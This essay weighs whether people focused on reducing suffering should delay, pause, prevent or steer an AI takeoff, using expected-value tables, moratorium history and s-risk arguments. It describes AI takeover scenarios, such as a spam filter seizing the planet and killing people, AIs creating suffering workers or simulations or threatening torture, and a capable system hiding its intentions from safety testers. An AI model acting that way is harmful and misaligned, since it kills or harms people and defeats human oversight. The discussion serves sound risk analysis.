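# Should We Try to Make an AI Takeoff Less Likely? Suffering, Existential Risk and the Objection from Cooperation

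## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. Some people who hold these views pay close attention to artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect machines much more capable than humans to steer the long-term future. They think such a future could contain far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, much of it perhaps in digital minds.

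A donor who thinks this way could pay for research on making advanced AI safe, or for a campaign to delay its arrival or stop it permanently, reasoning that an AI that is never built cannot cause suffering on a galactic scale. The campaign looks more direct, but many other people hope that the same technology will cure diseases and one day support an enormous number of happy lives, and a successful campaign would take that away from them. Friends who share her values may tell her that this alone rules out the campaign, because it would be uncooperative.

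Whether the friends are right depends partly on what "slowing AI" means, since a short delay is very different from a permanent ban. It also depends on how likely the good and bad futures are, and on how she weighs them against each other.

### Takeoff and the AI that could come out of it

Takeoff is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes a fast takeoff from a slow one. The essay comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute that studies how new technologies could cause suffering. A fast takeoff would last well under a year. Once an AI does AI research about as well as the people who built it, they can have it work on its own successor. The successor does the same job better, and the process repeats until it reaches some limit of hardware or ideas. A slow takeoff would last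 several years or even decades. Even ten or twenty years is not long for governments and the public to prepare for a change of this size.

Brian Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expected a slow takeoff. He thought that human-level minds would need a great deal of computing power and that researchers would add abilities in small steps. He also gave weight to an argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that a machine trying to improve itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialise and trade, as most ambitious people do. In one of Tomasik's scenarios, the consumer software of 2014 develops into digital assistants that learn their owners' wishes so well that by 2110 they run most of the world.

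On this account, a slow takeoff could still be dangerous. Tomasik pointed out that machines could become useful trading partners, then put human workers out of work, then gather political power, without any sudden change that would alarm people. The speed of a takeoff does affect who can influence it. In a fast takeoff, a handful of developers may determine the outcome, while in a slow one governments, firms and voters all have time to shape it. A donor who wants to change the outcome would therefore have to persuade different people in each case.

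Transformative AI is a broader term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Systems that took over most office work and laboratory research would qualify even if none of them could outthink its makers. So transformative AI could arrive some time before takeoff, and in principle takeoff might never follow.

Aligned AI has goals that match what its makers, or humanity, intend. For example, a powerful aligned system asked by a health ministry to reduce hospital infections would use methods that the ministry would approve of if it understood them. Uncontrolled AI is powerful AI that pursues goals nobody intended it to have. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a superintelligent spam filter whose engineers make minimising spam in people's inboxes its sole objective. The surest way to minimise spam is to seize the planet and kill everyone who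 might send it. The system could model human objections accurately, but nothing in its objective would make it take them into account.

The word "aligned" sounds more reassuring than its definition warrants, since an AI that faithfully carried out the wishes of a cruel dictator would be aligned with its maker. Tomasik preferred "controlled" and "uncontrolled" because "aligned" suggested to him that there is a morally correct target. He noted that better techniques for controlling AI would help bad people as well as good ones.

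### Extinction and suffering as separate dangers

Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI concerns existential risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An engineered virus that killed everyone is an example of the first kind. The second kind includes futures in which people survive but everything is permanently controlled by an AI whose goals everyone alive today would find worthless.

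An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor introduce the idea by analogy with individual lives. Most people accept that some fates are worse than death, such as long torture with no hope of rescue. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which a majority of seriously ill hospital patients judged even permanent confinement to bed or reliance on a feeding tube to be worse than dying. Those patients were imagining such conditions, and people may feel differently once they live with them, but some people who do live with them choose euthanasia where the law allows it. If a person can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilisation could presumably suffer one worse than extinction.

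The potential scale of suffering depends on how many minds space could support. Sotala and Gloor collect published estimates that the energy of a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, and that tens of millions of galaxies could be within reach. If one in a hundred of the minds around one star lived in agony, 10<sup>23</sup> minds would be suffering, more than ten trillion times the present human population. These figures describe what physics might permit, and they assume that computers can host minds that feel. Someone who is sure that computers cannot has much less reason to fear that AI will lead to suffering on this scale.

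An s-risk and extinction can each happen without the other. In the case just given, humanity or its descendants might be thriving, and ninety-nine minds in every hundred might be glad to be alive. The virus would cause terrible suffering for some months, but then no people would be left to suffer or to carry suffering beyond Earth. AI could also cause extinction without an s-risk. If the spam filter killed everyone and then spread through space with machinery that felt nothing, the Center on Long-Term Risk would count that as much better than other plausible outcomes, because it would contain no suffering. If the filter used workers that could feel pain instead, extinction and an s-risk would happen together.

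An action can lower one of the two dangers and raise the other. Preventing a deadly pandemic, for example, saves billions of lives but also keeps space colonization possible, along with any suffering it might bring. Sotala and Gloor accept that value systems will disagree about such trade-offs, and they recommend looking first for measures that reduce one danger without adding to the other. Working against an AI takeoff is not obviously one of those measures.

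### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

People with upside-focused and downside-focused views would compare three equally long futures differently. In the first, Earth goes on as it is today, with its poverty, illness and factory farms, and nothing lives anywhere else. In the second, happy beings fill many galaxies. In the third, just as many beings fill those galaxies, but nearly all of them are miserable. Almost everyone would rank the second future best and the third worst, but people disagree about how large the differences in value are. Those with an upside-focused view think the large difference is between the happy galaxies and today's Earth, while those with a downside-focused view think it is between today's Earth and the miserable galaxies.

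The distances matter because they determine what to work on. Suppose the unchanged Earth and the miserable galaxies each have a 10% chance of coming about. Turning the unchanged Earth into a small paradise in every case where it would come about would remove less suffering than cutting the chance of the miserable galaxies from 10% to 9%, because the galaxies hold far more beings. Calculations like this lead to a downside-focused view, a value system that in practice recommends preventing bad things first. An upside-focused view in practice recommends securing a very good and very large future first.

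Neither label implies a claim about whether happiness or suffering matters more in principle. A person who counts them equally will be upside-focused if she thinks that very good futures are easier to bring about than very bad ones are to avert, and downside-focused if she thinks the opposite. Two people with identical values can therefore land in different camps because they disagree about how the future is likely to go. That makes the border hard to draw, though some moral convictions push strongly towards the downside-focused camp whatever the facts. Sotala and Gloor describe several:

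- Helping people who exist matters more than adding new happy people. Someone who believes this would relieve a million people in pain before creating ten million happy ones.
- No quantity of happiness elsewhere can make up for suffering as bad as torture.
- Happiness is just the absence of suffering, so creating more of it has no value except where it relieves someone.
- The worse off someone is, the more it matters to help them.

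Classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, gives anyone optimistic about the future a reason to take the opposite view. It implies that an empty universe is a vast waste, and that astronomical suffering may be acceptable for the sake of even more happiness.

The camps differ in how they would rank a future with an astronomically large population in which 99% live very well and 1% suffer greatly. By the definition above, this future is an s-risk come true. Upside-focused people would nonetheless rank it close to a perfect paradise and think it well worth bringing about. People with a mildly downside-focused view would rank it roughly level with the Earth of today, and those with a strongly downside-focused view would rank it well below that, some way towards the miserable galaxies.

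The disagreement is over how heavily suffering counts. If a happy life scores +1, a life never lived scores 0 and a miserable life scores −*w*, where a larger *w* gives suffering more weight, then every hundred lives in this future, 99 happy and one miserable, add up to 99 − *w*. Classical utilitarians set *w* at 1, which gives a total of 98 out of a possible 100. The total falls to zero at *w* = 99, and for anyone who sets *w* higher, it would be better if this population had never existed. Someone who thinks that torture can never be outweighed has in effect set *w* at infinity. The scale is crude, since there is no agreed way to compare one life's happiness with another's misery, and a truly unbearable life might deserve a large *w* even without giving suffering special moral priority.

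A person whose figure is 50 scores the future at 49 per hundred and is glad that it exists. Yet turning one miserable life in it into a happy one would gain 51 points, while adding another happy life would gain only one. Unless happy lives are very easy to add, she should spend her effort on the sufferers. She is downside-focused in practice, but she would still oppose anyone who wanted to prevent this future altogether.

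Almost every value system favours a remedy that reaches only the suffering 1%. Only a strongly suffering-focused view could count it as a gain to prevent the 1% by preventing everyone from existing. So giving priority to suffering is not enough to justify the donor with her two plans in working against takeoff. She would also need to believe that the bad futures outweigh the good ones by her own measure, and that no narrower remedy is within her reach.

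### Where the debate comes from

When Tomasik wrote his essay, he had found no detailed analysis of how people who care most about preventing suffering should approach advanced AI. The Foundational Research Institute published the essay in May 2014. The institute had opened in July 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*. It took that name in March 2020, when it announced that it would concentrate on building a community of researchers who work on s-risks (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

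People outside that circle have since taken up the worry. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023), an article in a philosophy journal, starts from the possibility that humans will create artificial systems that suffer in astronomical amounts, and looks for a sensible way to act under that uncertainty. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of research on how laws and institutions could reduce the suffering that AI causes. *AAAI*, short for "an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", goes furthest, concluding that humanity should not attempt to create an AI at all, because people might cause it extreme suffering, and that even a very unlikely harm of this kind deserves serious consideration. It does, but whether a low probability of such harm can support a complete refusal depends on what the same AI might prevent or make possible, which is where the donor's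 difficulty began.

Tomasik thought slower progress towards human-level AI would probably be beneficial on balance, but he advised against lobbying for restrictions or trying to slow developers down, at least in the short term. He argued that developers were the allies that people worried about AI most needed, and that most of them did not want uncontrolled AI either. He was assuming a long timetable. His median estimate for human-level AI was about ninety years away, and he saw no project likely to produce anything dangerous within a decade or two. He allowed that developers might one day want governments to restrain them.

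In 2026 the heads of leading AI laboratories and some of their staff publicly called for slower development. People who prioritize reducing suffering now have to decide whether to support such calls, and whether to ask for more than the laboratories do.

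## Delaying, pausing, preventing and steering AI

People who call for slower AI development are asking for a delay, which would make takeoff come later without changing whether it comes. For example, someone might want laboratories to take twenty years over work they could finish in five, but still expect them to finish it. A heavy tax on the computing power used to train AI might cause such a delay.

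A conditional pause halts development until stated conditions hold. For example, a government could ban companies from training anything more capable than today's systems until independent testers can tell whether a system is hiding its goals. Prevention lowers the probability that takeoff ever happens. A permanent worldwide ban on the most advanced AI chips would be an attempt at prevention. Steering changes what kind of AI arrives, without aiming to change when or whether it does. Examples include the safety research that the donor could fund and a law against building machines that can feel pain.

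People use "slowing AI" to mean delaying, pausing or preventing it, which makes it easy to accept an argument for one and then act on another. Suppose the donor reads that safety researchers are falling behind and need ten more years. That gives her a reason to delay AI but not to prevent it permanently, because a method for controlling AI would be unnecessary if AI were never built.

### A formula for comparing them

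Let *p* be the probability that takeoff ever happens, and *a* the probability that the AI is aligned if it does. Let *A*, *U* and *N* be the value of a future with aligned AI, with uncontrolled AI and with no takeoff. The expected value of the future, which is the average over these outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is then:

*p*[*aA* + (1 − *a*)*U*] + (1 − *p*)*N*

The expression in square brackets is the average value of a future with takeoff. Each of the three values is an average over very different futures. *U* covers the spam filter whose machinery feels nothing and the one whose workers feel pain. *N* covers thousands of years of life much like today's and a virus that kills everyone before takeoff can happen.

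The same total can be written as *N* + *p*[*aA* + (1 − *a*)*U* − *N*], so lowering *p* improves it only if *aA* + (1 − *a*)*U* is less than *N*. Prevention is therefore good only if takeoff is on average worse than no takeoff, and showing that some takeoffs would be terrible is not enough to establish that.

Alignment research aims to raise *a*, turning some uncontrolled futures into aligned ones. It matters only if takeoff happens, which has probability *p*, so raising *a* is worth *p*(*A* − *U*) per unit. This value doesn't depend on *N*, so the donor can judge whether such research does good without deciding whether a world with advanced AI is better than one without it. The research does good only if *A* is greater than *U*, and it would do harm if an aligned future somehow contained more suffering than an uncontrolled one.

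Steering can also improve the outcomes themselves. Safeguards that make an uncontrolled AI less likely to create suffering minds would raise *U*, and each unit increase in *U* would add *p*(1 − *a*) to the total.

Two people who both put *p* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.5 can still reach very different totals, as these invented figures show. The upside-focused person scores the aligned future, with its galaxies of happy beings, at 100, an Earth without takeoff at 1 and an uncontrolled future at 0. Her total is 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.2 × 1 = 40.2. The downside-focused person expects some suffering even in an aligned future, because that future spans so many worlds. She scores it at −10, the uncontrolled future at −20 and an Earth without takeoff at −1. Her total is 0.8 × (0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × −20) + 0.2 × −1 = −12.2.

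| View | *A* | *U* | *N* | Total | Effect of lowering *p* by one percentage point | Effect of raising *a* by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-focused | 100 | 0 | 1 | 40.2 | −0.49 | +0.80 |
| Downside-focused | −10 | −20 | −1 | −12.2 | +0.14 | +0.08 |

The two disagree about prevention but agree about alignment research. For the downside-focused person, lowering *p* by one point does nearly twice as much good as raising *a* by one point, but where she should give also depends on how much her money would change each. If it could either raise *a* by two points or lower *p* by one, she should still fund the research.

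On these figures, the upside-focused person would favour prevention only if the chance of alignment were below 1%. The downside-focused person would favour it even if alignment were certain, because she scores the aligned future at −10 and prevention at −1. Many downside-focused people would score the aligned future higher. If one of them set *A* at 5 and kept the other figures, she would want takeoff to go ahead if the chance of alignment were above 76%.

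Each person can use these units to compare futures by her own values, but they can't be used to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss. Adding the two totals would therefore be a mistake, and the upside-focused person's larger numbers don't mean that she has more at stake. Multiplying all her figures by a thousand would change none of her choices, and it would not make her concerns a thousand times as important.

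### What extra time could change

The formula contains no dates, so a delay that moved takeoff from 2035 to 2045 and changed nothing else would leave both totals unchanged. Anyone who argues for delay therefore has to name something that would improve in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical study of how fast to scale up a risky technology, considers two possibilities. People may learn whether the technology is dangerous before they use it on a large scale. They may also make it less dangerous through new laws, institutions or technical fixes. The study models the second possibility by letting a bad technology turn into a good one over time, at a rate that may fall as its scale increases.

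Making AI less dangerous raises *a*. If ten more years of research raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.6, the upside-focused total would rise by 8 and the downside-focused total by 0.8. Learning how dangerous AI is doesn't reduce the danger, and helps only if somebody would act differently as a result. With the figures in the table, the downside-focused person would refuse takeoff whatever she learned about its chances of alignment, so the information alone would be worth nothing to her.

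An argument for a short delay may not justify a long one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares dangers that accumulate year by year, such as asteroid strikes, with the one-off danger of introducing a new technology. Because AI is probably the most dangerous new technology, another year of preparation might lower the total risk, but hundreds of years probably would not. Each year of alignment research would probably achieve less than the year before, while someone could still create another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. At some point that risk would outweigh the benefit of more research.

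In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, then lets the launch date vary. Waiting is better if safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe quickly enough to outweigh the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime. Once waiting is an option, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes little or no progress. On this reasoning, supporters of prevention have to assume the failure of the safety research that supporters of delay rely on.

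Delay could also matter for a reason unrelated to safety research. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. The same reasoning applies to delay. If an asteroid were going to end civilisation on a fixed date, delaying AI by ten years would mean ten fewer years of its benefits. But if humanity is going to destroy itself with its own technology, the delay might postpone that too, giving people ten more years. Because so little is known about which case is closer to the truth, Ord suggests either studying the question further or trying to change where humanity is going rather than how soon it gets there. The second option favours steering AI over delaying it.

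### Pauses that may never end

A moratorium that only delays a technology looks the same at first as one that ends up preventing it. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and soon resumed them. The 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, also ended. Other moratoriums have become law. A halt to nuclear tests in 1958 came before the 1963 treaty that still bans tests above ground, and many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for a planned three months and eventually closed all its nuclear power stations.

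If the same thing happened to an AI pause, *p* would fall from 0.8 to 0. By the table's figures, the upside-focused person would lose 39.2 and the downside-focused person would gain 11.2, so they could campaign for the same bill while hoping for opposite results.

Bostrom describes how a pause could go on indefinitely even if everyone meant it to end. He suggests that officials could keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge could also change, and each new group might have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent an indefinite pause in most cases, but worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

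How long a pause can last therefore depends on who enforces it. If a leading company stops for six months to test its system, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A strictly enforced global ban could last much longer because development could not continue elsewhere. Even supporters of such a ban may not want it to be permanent. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. He adds that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses, so in the terms used here they want a very long delay.

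A conditional pause may never end, because its conditions may be impossible to meet. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international organisation that would develop advanced AI under strict safety rules. If the organisation could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. The proposal acknowledges that safety research could be slow and that there is little empirical evidence so far for the hoped-for safer designs. Strict proof may also be impossible in principle if a capable system can hide its intentions from its examiners. In that case, a halt "until proven safe" would amount to prevention, even if its supporters intended only a pause.

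In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, published a statement against developing superintelligence. The prohibition could end without proof of safety, once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The second condition could keep the ban in place even after every scientist was satisfied, and it could matter more to some signatories than the first. One of them explained in *The perpetual technological cage* that he had signed because everyone would share the risks while the United States or China, or both, would keep the benefits. He supports the pause but would probably oppose prevention, since he might accept some risk to build superintelligence if all of humanity stood to benefit.

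The value of a conditional pause depends on the mistakes its tests make. Suppose, unrealistically, that a test lets every aligned system through and stops every uncontrolled one for good. Each uncontrolled future would then become a future without takeoff. The upside-focused total would rise from 40.2 to 40.6 and the downside-focused total from −12.2 to −4.6, so both people should support the pause. But if the test also permanently stopped more than about one aligned system in a hundred, the upside-focused person would be better off with no test. She rates an uncontrolled future almost the same as one without takeoff, and would accept a stricter test if she thought the uncontrolled future much worse. She would also accept one if developers whose systems failed could repair them and try again, since the test would then be a way to raise *a*. Bostrom found that launching sooner when tests go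 well and later when they go badly does better than any fixed delay, provided the people in charge respond to the results.

A global catastrophe could halt AI without anyone deciding to, but this would probably work more like a delay than like prevention, and hardly anyone would wish for it anyway. After a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, the survivors might have no chip factories and no electricity to run them, but they or their descendants might rebuild. One informal estimate from the suffering-focused side, made after conversations with people who had studied recovery from collapse, gives an 80 to 93% chance that such a catastrophe would only postpone the colonisation of space. If the same odds apply to takeoff, *p* would fall from 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.74. The downside-focused total would improve by between 0.8 and 2.2, before counting the misery of the catastrophe itself. Even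 that could be an overestimate, because the rebuilt civilisation might be more hostile and less careful than today's. If *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.39, the smaller of these gains would disappear.

### Differential progress

Differential progress means advancing knowledge and technology that make the future safer faster than those that make it more dangerous. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a version for AI, in which safety work would outpace capability work. Tomasik adopted their idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), but said he would speak of reducing suffering rather than risk. He also extended it well beyond AI research. He wanted wisdom to keep up with technology, and by wisdom he meant things like philosophical reflection, tolerance and institutions that help people with different values cooperate.

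Tomasik asked his readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were about to build general AI. He thought their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but that they would have missed the centuries of moral and political learning that came afterwards. On this account, what matters is how wise people are when AI arrives, which makes economic growth hard to judge. Richer societies tend to be more peaceful and reflective, but growth also brings AI closer. A society that reached the same level of wealth more slowly might have had more time to adapt, or it might have fought over a stagnant economy. Tomasik came to no firm conclusion.

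This is steering because it concerns the order in which things arrive, which delaying everything by ten years would not change. Changing the order may still involve slowing something down. Tomasik thought that promoting faster computer hardware was probably bad, because it would leave less time to prepare and let more groups join the race. It could also make takeoff more abrupt if programmers discovered how to build general AI when they already had far more computing power than they needed. He was also wary of research on artificial consciousness, and imagined violent video games advertising enemies that could really feel.

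A slowdown that only careful people observe could make the order worse. If the laboratories most worried about suffering stopped work, their rivals would be more likely to build the first very powerful system. In the formula, *p* might hardly change while *a* fell. Tomasik therefore wanted caution to spread to all countries and parties. He worried less about an American slowdown that China did not match, partly because most civilian technology crosses borders and he thought the United States tended to set the pace in military technology.

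Climate policy is a working example of differential progress. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, point out that governments have promoted low-emission technologies ahead of others to limit global warming, and propose a similar approach to other dangers. The paper distinguishes technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, from lower-risk substitutes, such as a wind farm in place of a coal-fired power station.

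Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, recommends such a replacement for general AI. Governments would impose hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Companies would build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three of great autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks it could provide much of the medicine and science that people hope to get from more powerful systems. He accepts that humanity might choose to go further once it knows how to do so safely. The limits are therefore a conditional pause, though one that could last forever, and building the tools is a form of steering. A donor could support building the tools while opposing the limits.

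Technologies that protect people from dangerous uses of AI may not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which advanced AI eventually reaches many groups, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation would not deter all of them, so every important domain would need a working defence. Some future weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against, and good defences against cyberattacks would be little help against a new pathogen.

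Tomasik called differential progress "positive-sum" because people with different values can all gain from it, since wiser people waste less on conflict and find compromises more easily. But he gave two examples in which wisdom could leave one side worse off. In one, a Stone Age tribe wants to keep nature as it is and another wants to develop the land. While neither knows how to change much, the first tribe gets its way by default. If both learn more, the second tribe might be able to clear the forests, although the two tribes might instead agree on modest development that leaves most of the land alone.

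His other example was a shelter in which a few people could survive a global catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Many altruists favour such shelters because they want humanity to colonise space. Tomasik thought that suffering reducers should probably oppose them, because they make space colonisation more likely without making people more humane. Suppose that ten people would work for the shelters and one against them, and that better education multiplies both groups by a hundred. Net support for the shelters then grows from nine people to 900. By Tomasik's values, the education would have done harm in this case, though he hoped that there were few others like it.

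## The argument that preventing takeoff would prevent suffering

Tomasik's complaint about the shelters was that they make space colonisation more likely. Takeoff would probably do far more than any shelter to bring colonisation about, so a suffering reducer who accepts the complaint has a reason to prevent takeoff too. Tomasik wrote that he would prefer nobody to colonise the cosmos, since doing so would probably multiply the number of feeling beings astronomically, and their suffering with it. The full argument has five steps:

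1. Takeoff makes large-scale space colonisation much more likely.
2. Colonisation multiplies the number of minds.
3. Some of those minds will suffer unless someone powerful prevents it.
4. A future without takeoff stays small.
5. People with a downside-focused view should therefore want takeoff to be less likely.

The downside-focused person in the table scored an aligned future at −10 and an uncontrolled one at −20, and thought them equally likely. Takeoff therefore has an average score of −15 for her, compared with −1 for an Earth without takeoff, so lowering *p* by one percentage point gains 0.14. Steps 1 to 3 are her reasons for the −15, and step 4 is her reason for the −1. An objection to any of these steps matters to her only if it brings the two scores closer together, and it defeats the argument only if it makes takeoff score at least as high as no takeoff. Step 5 is about what she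 should hope for by her own values. It does not settle whether she may work for it against the wishes of others.

### Why takeoff would lead to space colonisation

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and almost all resources are beyond Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that most superintelligent AIs would eventually colonise space, even those with modest goals such as protecting the White House. People with a modest goal usually stop when the result is good enough, but developers tend to build AI systems that look for the best option they can find, as a chess program looks for the best move. Such a system, if 99.99% sure it had reached its goal, might use the computing power of a whole galaxy to become 99.991% sure. It would also have reason to build factories and defences, and it would eventually have to leave Earth to survive the expansion of the sun. An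 aligned AI might colonise space simply because its makers wanted it to.

Tomasik looked for exceptions, AIs that might kill everyone without colonising space. An AI that needed only a good-enough plan might try simple plans first, and so might kill everyone without leaving Earth. He thought that even an AI that cared only about pressing its own reward button would expand into space if it were sufficiently advanced, to guard against aliens or to find out whether it could change physics and press the button more times before the stars burned out. Military drones would be too simple to colonise anything, but he doubted that they could kill everyone.

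Developers could also try to build an AI that stays on Earth. This would be a form of steering, and it would give a suffering reducer much of what she hopes to get from prevention. One difficulty, according to Tomasik, is that anyone who could reliably stop an AI from colonising space could probably control it in other ways too.

Colonisation might also happen without takeoff, since humans or their biological descendants could spread through space with ordinary computers as tools. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this, but expects a superintelligent AI to colonise faster and more efficiently, and so to turn much more matter into computers. The speed may not matter much, because galaxies last for billions of years and colonists who set out a few thousand years late would lose very little of what they could have used. Efficiency matters more because it determines how many minds each star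 can support.

Suppose that a world without takeoff had a 20% chance of colonising space anyway, with results as bad as those of an average takeoff. Its score would fall from −1 to −3.8, and lowering *p* by one point would gain 0.11 instead of 0.14. If the slower colonists created only half as much suffering, the gain would be about 0.13. The gain would disappear only if colonisation were as likely and as bad without takeoff as with it.

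### Where the suffering could come from

Over the past century, farmers have bred enormous numbers of animals because people wanted cheap meat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. The animals' suffering was a by-product of meeting that demand. The guide calls s-risks that would arise this way "incidental", and those in which someone intends the harm "agential".

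Worker machines are an obvious source of incidental suffering. An AI spreading through space would need them to mine planets and make repairs in unfamiliar places. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such workers might be able to suffer, because sentience appears to be linked to intelligence and learning. Tomasik reasoned that a robot that has to find its way around and avoid damage may need something that works like fear or stress, and that this might feel like fear or stress to the robot. He suggested that even if the AI switched off a robot's fear before sending it into battle, the robot might be distressed at losing its head, because it could no longer serve the AI's goals.

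There might not be many such workers. Tomasik considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of an unintended goal. He thought that once its factories were running, simple machines could do almost all the work by fixed routines, with a few intelligent supervisors. He also quoted the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness. In people, consciousness goes with new tasks that need attention, and an expert in everything would rarely meet one. If this is right, colonisation could add a vast amount of machinery but very few minds, and step 2 would fail. This is less likely where many AIs compete, since each would need workers that could predict its rivals' actions and react quickly.

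Simulations could cause suffering too. An AI might want to know how common intelligent aliens are, what they value and whether they build AIs of their own. It could try to find out by simulating evolution on many planets with different starting conditions. If the simulated animals could feel, each run might repeat millions of years of hunger, disease and predation. Tomasik once scored the suffering that a typical uncontrolled AI might cause, using numbers he described as made up. He gave experiments and simulations four times the weight of suffering in workers and in the AI's own internal programs.

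A simulation can cause suffering only if computers can host minds and the simulation is detailed enough to contain some. Tomasik pointed out that computers simulate the folding of a single protein far more slowly than the protein folds in reality. He doubted that a computer smaller than a planet could ever simulate the planet exactly. An AI would therefore have to simplify, and ecologists already learn a good deal from models much too crude to contain anything like an animal's mind. But he also thought the AI might simulate most of the planet roughly and save the detail for living things, which are the parts that could suffer.

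The war scenario depends least on assumptions about digital minds, because the victims could be living creatures. Two civilisations expanding from different stars might fight along an enormous frontier, or rival AIs might fight for control of Earth during takeoff. One side might threaten to torture minds that the other cares about, and carry out the threat if the other refused to give way. The guide adds that an AI could become vengeful if it developed under the kind of competition that made humans vengeful. But war would require either another civilisation within reach or several powerful AIs on Earth that fail to come to terms. Tomasik expected competition to end eventually, because one faction would win or the factions would reach a stable agreement.

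Someone powerful could prevent much of this. An AI that cared about suffering would accept some inefficiency to avoid it, perhaps by running cruder simulations or designing workers that were happy most of the time, whereas an indifferent AI would create a suffering worker for the slightest gain. Step 3 therefore depends on how often takeoff would produce an AI that cares, and on whether trying and failing to build one could be worse than not trying.

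### How much depends on digital sentience

Most of these mechanisms require machines that can feel. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the main theories in the philosophy of mind allow for such machines. Functionalists think that something has a mind because of what its parts do, so a computer whose parts did the same things as a brain's would have a mind. Philosophers such as David Chalmers and Galen Strawson believe that consciousness cannot be reduced to anything else, but their views also allow for sentient computers in some circumstances.

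The same essay describes a perfect computer copy of someone's brain, connected to a robot body with an expressive face. The robot would insist that it was conscious, just as the person would, and few listeners could be certain that it was wrong. But this argument is about copied brains, and a mining robot with a few learned aversions is much less like a person. A colonised galaxy would probably contain many more mining robots than copied brains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide acknowledges that it is philosophically controversial whether digital minds can suffer.

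Even someone who doubts that computers can feel may have to take the argument seriously. People who want to reduce s-risks often point out that a 5% credence in digital sentience is enough, because the possible numbers are so large. In the earlier example, one in a hundred of the minds around a single star were in agony, which made 10<sup>23</sup> sufferers. With a 5% chance that such minds can feel, the expected number is 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, about 600 billion times the present human population. If that future had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected number would still be about 600,000 times the present population. Someone certain that only living tissue can feel has less to worry about, but an AI that found feeling minds useful might grow living tissue to get them.

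With less extreme numbers, a 5% credence that machines can feel might not be enough. Suppose the downside-focused person chose her −10 and −20 on the assumption that machines can certainly feel, and that a takeoff without feeling machines would score 0. At a credence of 5%, an average takeoff would then score −0.75. This is slightly better than the −1 for an Earth without takeoff, where the victims are people and animals whose ability to suffer is much less in doubt. Prevention would be worthwhile for her only if her credence were above about 7%. If she thought takeoff was a thousand times as bad as an Earth without it, rather than fifteen times, a credence above 0.1% would be enough. So she has to estimate how large the colonised future would be before she can say whether a small credence is enough.

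Critics call this kind of reasoning Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, because an enormous stake makes up for a small probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that smarter-than-human AI and space colonisation both fit the known laws of physics, and that it would be very surprising if either were impossible. This is a good answer to someone who thinks colonisation is a fantasy, but it is less help against doubts about sentience, because the known laws of physics do not settle which machines, if any, can feel.

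### How bad an average colonised future would be

The argument is most persuasive when the choice is between an unchanged Earth and galaxies full of miserable beings. In a common version of this comparison, nine in ten of the inhabitants suffer moderately, the rest suffer severely or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness. Almost everyone would choose the unchanged Earth. But preventing takeoff would rule out good takeoffs as well as bad ones, and futures this bad are probably very rare. Most futures with space colonisation would probably contain both happiness and suffering.

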